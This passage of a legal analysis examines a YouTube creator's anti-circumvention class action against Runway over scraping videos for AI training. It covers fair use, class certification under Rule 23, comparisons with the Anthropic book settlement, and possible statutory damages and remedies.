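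The parties would also dispute who bears the burden of proof. A defendant normally has to prove fair use, but the Federal Circuit required the plaintiff to prove the connection to infringement. Either way, fair use depends heavily on evidence about the use and its effect on the market, so it would rarely end a suit on a motion to dismiss.

If courts do not require a nexus, Runway would have to persuade them that fair use is a defence to circumvention itself. The creators answer that section 1201(c)(1) preserves fair use only as a defence to infringement. *MDY* supports them, because a defence to infringement does not obviously apply to a claim that does not involve infringement. But the Ninth Circuit expressly left the question open, because MDY had not argued that using Glider was fair use.

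### California or New York

If Gardner's case is still in Los Angeles, *MDY* binds the judge. Gardner would not have to show a nexus, and Runway could rely on fair use only if it won the argument the Ninth Circuit left open.

If the case has moved to New York, Runway has more room to argue. Engelmayer treated the nexus as unsettled there. *Chamberlain* does not bind a New York judge either, but Runway could ask the court to follow it and then defend its copying as fair use.

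Second Circuit precedent is not very encouraging for Runway, though. In *Corley*, the DVD case, the court rejected the argument that section 1201(c)(1) allows people to break encryption in order to make fair use of a film, because the law concerns how people get past digital protections and not what they do with the material afterwards. Runway could point out that *Corley* concerned a website publisher who distributed a decryption program, whereas the creators accuse Runway of circumventing protections to use the videos itself.

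Runway would have to make that argument to Judge Kaplan, who is hearing the consolidated New York case. He was also the trial judge in the DVD case, where he ruled in 2000 that fair use was no defence to distributing the program.

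## Class certification and damages

Even if Gardner's section 1201 claim succeeds, he can recover only for his own videos unless a court lets him represent other creators. Certifying a class could raise Runway's liability from a small sum to hundreds of millions of dollars. If his suit has joined the New York case, lead counsel there will ask for certification in his place, but the same federal rule applies in both courts.

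### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four conditions for any class action:

- the class has too many members for all of them to join the suit
- they share a question whose answer will settle something central to every claim
- the representative's claim is typical of theirs
- the representative and the lawyers will protect their interests

A class that seeks damages usually has to meet two more conditions. Questions shared by the class must predominate over those that differ from member to member, and a class action must be better than other ways of resolving the dispute. Gardner will need evidence that his case meets every condition. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Order re Motions to Certify Class and Exclude Experts*, a 2023 ruling in a suit against YouTube, that plaintiffs must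 prove the conditions by a preponderance of the evidence.

The class should be large enough. Gardner estimates that it has more than a million members, and even the owners of the roughly 3,900 channels on the leaked spreadsheet would be too many to join individually. He also has good common questions, which probably have the same answers for most of the videos: whether YouTube's protections control access, and whether Runway's crawler got past them. In an infringement suit, Runway might argue fair use differently for a comedy sketch than for a golf lesson, but the court can skip that inquiry here if fair use is no defence to circumvention.

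Typicality is harder for Gardner personally, because he has yet to show that Runway took any of his own videos.

Gardner argues that a class action is better than individual suits because each creator's injury is small compared with the cost of suing. Anthropic made the opposite argument when book authors sued it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*, its lawyers said that Congress had designed statutory damages "to give litigation value to each individual case", but the judge certified a class anyway. Anthropic's argument is plausible for a creator like Spagnola, who has 1,200 videos. But a creator with ten videos could recover at most $25,000, assuming one act per video, and paying an expert to examine Runway's crawler could easily cost more.

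### A definition that depends on winning

Gardner's class consists of American "creators and/or rights-holders" whose YouTube videos Runway extracted "through circumvention of YouTube's TPMs" (technological protection measures). The court therefore can't tell who belongs to the class until it decides whether Runway circumvented anything. If Runway wins on that point, the class has no members, so the judgment binds only Gardner and every other creator can still sue. Lawyers call this a fail-safe class, and courts often refuse to certify one.

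Gardner could fix this by defining the class as the owners of videos that Runway downloaded from YouTube, whether or not the downloads were illegal. He has reserved the right to change the definition after discovery, and a judge can also rewrite it. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) reports that Judge William Alsup created the authors' class himself after both sides had filed their briefs.

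The words "and/or" are more troublesome because a video's creator and its copyright owner may be different people with competing claims to the same money.

### Who owns each video

The plaintiffs in Donato's case failed on the question of ownership. The composer Maria Schneider and two companies had sued YouTube for denying most copyright owners access to Content ID, its tool for finding copies of their works. Schneider had appointed a company to administer her music, and that company passed its duties to another, which gave YouTube a broad licence in 2014. Schneider said nobody had told her about it. A representative of another plaintiff couldn't say which of two companies with the same name owned that plaintiff's works.

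Donato refused to certify any of the four proposed classes because the court would have had to examine ownership and licences claim by claim. In *Class Certification Denied Over Rightsowners' Demands for Content ID Access*, Goldman (2023) asks how YouTube could be expected to work out who controls Schneider's rights if she could not. He is sceptical of all class actions by copyright owners.

Other judges have had similar doubts. Donato quoted the statement that "copyright claims are poor candidates for class-action treatment" from a 2013 New York decision, also about YouTube. Tushnet (2013) notes that the plaintiffs in that case had not explained how they would identify class members around the world or prove what each owned. Donato also cited a January 2023 ruling in which Judge Kaplan, who now presides over the New York suits against Runway, refused to certify a copyright class for lack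 of common questions. Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* reports that in July 2026 a California judge was inclined to refuse to certify a class of artists suing Meta over advertisements.

Often one person films a YouTube video and uploads it. Other videos involve an employer, a co-host or a production company, and a single video may contain music and clips that belong to several more people. The court has to know whom to pay and who owns the copyright, since the claim depends on the owner's lack of consent. Gardner could argue that ownership doesn't matter because section 1203 lets "any person injured" sue, not only copyright owners, but he would still need to show that the owner didn't consent.

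Creators can sue under section 1201 without registering their videos, but a class of mostly unregistered videos lacks a public record of who owns each one.

Existing licences should be less of a problem for Gardner than for the authors and artists suing Google over AI training. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that Google obtains broad licences through its many platforms, and that Judge Eumi Lee questioned at a February 2026 hearing whether she could group the plaintiffs' claims into classes. Miller (2026), in *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*, reports that the plaintiffs responded that Google wronged them all in the same way, by systematically copying millions of works.

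ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Lee had earlier told those plaintiffs to state precisely which classes they wanted, because their definition had shifted during the case. She does not appear to have ruled on certification. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) reports that in October the parties were opposing a request by seven textbook authors to lead their own subclass.

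Uploading a video to YouTube does not give Runway a licence to use it. Runway could have deals with particular rights-holders, since its chief executive has mentioned partnerships. It would have to produce evidence of those deals, because Ninth Circuit precedent does not let a defendant defeat class certification by speculating that class members differ.

### Which videos Runway took

Gardner proposes to identify class members through Runway's records. He describes those records as information about "the individuals who accessed their content", which is odd because it sounds like a list of viewers. The wording would make more sense in a complaint about a data breach, and his lawyers say their experience includes privacy and data security cases.

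A company that downloads whole channels needs some way to keep track of the files, and YouTube gives every video a unique identifier. If Runway stored its files under those identifiers, listing the videos could be fairly easy. If it renamed the files or deleted its logs, the plaintiffs would have to start from The Atlantic's Gen-3 dataset and the leaked spreadsheet, and find evidence connecting those lists to the crawler.

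*Bartz* shows how important such records can be. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million book files from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, along with catalogues of their titles, authors and standard book numbers. It also downloaded 196,640 files from a third collection, Books3, which had no separate catalogue, and some of those files had uninformative names, such as "math".

In the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup certified a class for the two catalogued libraries but not for Books3, because the plaintiffs had shown no reliable way to identify its books in bulk. He was less receptive to Anthropic's complaints about errors in those libraries' catalogues. Anthropic held the relevant information, and its expert would not estimate whether the error rate was above one per cent. Runway would be in a similar position if it kept good records but argued that nobody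 could tell what it had taken.

### The class in *Bartz*

The authors sued Anthropic for infringement, not circumvention, and Alsup defined their class so that most questions about ownership were settled in advance. A book had to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner had to have registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Courts presume that the facts on such a certificate are correct, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove ownership of each book from scratch.

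Alsup also required the plaintiffs to file a list of the books, with the author, publisher and registration number for each. Anyone claiming money had to swear that they owned the right to copy the book, and had to notify others who might have a share. He allowed only one recovery per book, and expected few disputes because authors and publishers already do business together.

The final list had 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million files, partly because some files were duplicates and partly because the registration rule excluded many authors. A similar rule for YouTube would make Gardner's class much easier to manage but would exclude most of the people he wants to represent.

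A court could instead presume that whoever runs a channel owns its videos, and let other claimants come forward. YouTube's identifiers would make the list of videos at least as precise as the list of books, but the presumption would be weaker because no government record supports it. Google has contact details for channel owners, which would help the plaintiffs notify the class if they could get them.

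Alsup's ruling is encouraging for creators, but no appeals court has approved it. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification, and the request was still pending when the parties settled. Alsup had already held Anthropic liable for the pirated copies, so the authors had a much stronger case than any YouTube creator has against Runway so far.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each listed book before costs and fees. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes it as the first major settlement in an AI copyright case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).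 By then claimants had come forward for 91.3 per cent of the works.

She also cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that this leaves roughly $3,127 per claimed work, which authors often have to split with their publishers.

Several people appealed in August. Two of the appeals came from law firms that want a share of the fees, so they may not delay payments. A class member filed another on 31 August, objecting among other things to the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. That appeal could delay payments for longer. Even without appeals, authors would have been paid in stages, because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027.

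### What Runway might owe

The creators can't expect as much per video as authors are due to receive per book in *Bartz*. Section 1203 caps statutory damages at $2,500 per act of circumvention, which is less than the average payment in that case. For copyright infringement, a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the defendant acted wilfully.

Total damages depend more on the number of acts of circumvention than on the sum awarded for each. If Runway circumvented YouTube's protections once for each of Spagnola's 1,200 videos, Businessing could claim between $240,000 and $3 million. The table applies the same range per act to larger groups.

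| What the court counts | Acts | At $200 each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act for each channel on the leaked spreadsheet | 3,900 | $780,000 | $9.75 million |
| One act for each video, using the spreadsheet's minimum | 100,000 | $20 million | $250 million |
| One act for each of Gardner's estimated class members | 1 million | $200 million | $2.5 billion |
| One act for each video in Gardner's industry-wide figure | 15 million | $3 billion | $37.5 billion |

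An award of $200 million would be about 4 per cent of Runway's $5.3 billion valuation, and roughly equal to Sacra's estimate of its annual recurring revenue. An award of $2.5 billion would be almost half the valuation. Runway would probably struggle to pay it, since a valuation is the price investors put on a company's shares, not the cash it holds.

The public evidence best fits the second row and does not support Gardner's numbers in the last two. Even the top of the second row's range, $250 million, is less than the $315 million Runway raised in February, although discovery could show that Runway took many more videos than the spreadsheet covers.

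### What counts as one act

The statute does not define an act of circumvention. Gardner counts each "extraction or use" of a video as a violation. Runway could argue that it ran one crawler as part of one project and committed at most one act, or perhaps one for each channel.

How a court should count acts of circumvention may depend on which of YouTube's protections the plaintiffs prove were circumvented. Under their account of the rolling cipher, a downloader has to work out a new signature to get each file, so every video involves a separate act. When YouTube blocks a crawler's internet address, the crawler gets past the block only by switching to a new one, and it might then download hundreds of videos before being blocked again. A court might therefore count the switches, which would produce fewer acts and make it difficult to say which creator each one injured. The address-blocking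 theory helps the creators show that YouTube controls access, but could leave them with much smaller damages.

If the cipher is the access control, the most natural reading seems to be that each downloaded video counts as one act. This reading is also the easiest to apply, because the list that identifies the class would also give the number of acts.

### Reduced awards and late claims

A court may award any sum within the statutory range that it considers just. It can go below $200 if Runway proves that it didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that it was violating section 1201. The law on scraping YouTube was unsettled when Runway was building Gen-3, which helps the company. Its alleged use of proxies is less helpful because it suggests that Runway expected Google to object, though Runway could have expected that without thinking it was violating section 1201.

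The court may triple the award against someone who violates section 1201 again within three years of a judgment, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal statutes. This would affect Runway only if it lost a case and then continued to violate the section.

A very large award might also be unconstitutional. When Martínez-Olguín rejected some authors' objections that Anthropic was paying too little, she quoted an earlier warning that a multibillion-dollar verdict carries risks, because huge statutory awards to large classes may violate the defendant's right to due process. Even the $200 minimum could raise this problem if the class had millions of claims. The risk gives both sides a reason to settle for less than the statute appears to allow.

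The Copyright Act gives creators three years to sue, both for infringement and for violations of section 1201. If that period starts with each download, Gardner's suit covers downloads since 23 February 2023, which probably include many of the videos collected for a model that Runway released in June 2024. Courts in California and New York have generally started the period later, when the plaintiff discovered the violation or should have discovered it. Most creators could hardly have known about the downloads before 404 Media's report in July 2024.

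Filing a proposed class action also normally pauses the deadline for members' individual claims until the court decides on certification. If the court refuses to certify the class, a creator can still sue alone. Schneider lost claims over 121 videos because of YouTube's shorter, one-year limit, but she was suing YouTube itself.

### An injunction and the trained model

Gardner also asks the court to forbid Runway from infringing creators' exclusive rights, but his suit does not claim infringement. A ban on circumventing YouTube's protections would fit the suit better, since section 1203 allows injunctions against circumvention. He would also need evidence that Runway is likely to circumvent those protections again, which a leak about a 2024 model does not provide.

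A court that refused to certify a class for damages could still certify one for an injunction. Rule 23(b)(2) mainly requires that the defendant treated the members in a way that makes a single order suitable for all of them, and common questions need not predominate. As a fallback, Gardner also asks for a class limited to particular issues. The court could then decide once whether YouTube has an access control and leave ownership and damages to individual suits. Donato refused a similar request from Schneider.

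Losing a model may worry Runway more than an order to stop scraping. During a case, a court can impound devices or products that it thinks the defendant used in a violation. PolicyRisk adds that a final judgment can require the defendant to modify or destroy such products. Gardner mentions impoundment but does not ask the court to destroy Gen-3.

If he did, he could argue that Gen-3 is a product involved in the violation, because Runway circumvented YouTube's protections to build it. Runway would answer that the circumvention ended once it had the files, and that the model itself did not circumvent anything. Runway has the better argument, because the provision fits the crawler, which did the circumventing, much better than it fits a model, particularly if Runway also trained the model on licensed footage.

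*Bartz* offers little help to creators who want a model deleted. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated copies of books, but when an author asked it to delete its models as well, Martínez-Olguín ruled that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had stated that it did not train any commercially released model on the pirated libraries. Runway has made no such statement about YouTube and Gen-3, so a court that found circumvention would have more reason to consider ordering the model's deletion. The creators could more easily use the possibility of such an order as leverage in settlement talks, by asking Runway to delete the downloaded files and stop using them to train new models.
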